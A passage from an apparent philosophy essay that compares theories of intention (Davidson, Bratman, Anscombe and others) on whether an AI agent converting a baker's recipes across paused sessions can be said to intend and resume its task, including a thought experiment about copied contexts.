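| Davidson | No more than the baker at her door, as there is no movement to explain | Whether text and weights together can be a mental state that causes the next command |
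| McDowell | Yes, if it has an intention at all | Whether it can keep track of its progress |
| Thompson and Russell | Yes, if the conversion is its own action | Whether the agent is converting the recipes or the baker is, by means of it |
| Bratman | In part | Whether the request will limit what it considers when the harness next calls |
| Tenenbaum | Yes, if it has an end | Whether anything counts as the agent's end and not just the baker's |
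| Anscombe | Doubtful | Whether reading its own record can give it practical knowledge |
| Grünbaum | No, if only the text remains | Whether a habit of following notes can amount to a commitment |
| Cohen and Levesque | Yes, if it doesn't give up too soon | What it does later |
| Müller | Yes, if its strategy leads to 240 converted recipes | Whether a model's tendencies count as a strategy |

On McDowell's view, the agent can tell where it is in the task from the progress file and the recipes. But if the baker had asked it to publish the recipes at six, it couldn't have recognised that six had come, and she would have had to set a timer in the harness. A sleeping person can't tell the time either, but she can wake up by herself.

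Tenenbaum's theory allows an action to include gaps in which the agent does nothing, so it fits the pause better than Bratman's does. But while the laptop is shut, the agent does nothing that its end could limit, so the end can only limit what the agent would do at the next call. We can test this by copying the context and giving the copy a conflicting request, which we can't do with a human baker.

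Copying raises a problem that the baker's case doesn't. Suppose the harness starts two sessions from the agent's context at seven o'clock, and both go on to recipe 91. Each has the same record, request and claim to be continuing what the agent was doing the night before. An intention could play the roles Bratman describes in both sessions. If resuming an activity requires being the very agent who began it, at most one session has resumed it, and nothing in their contexts, weights or behaviour could determine which.
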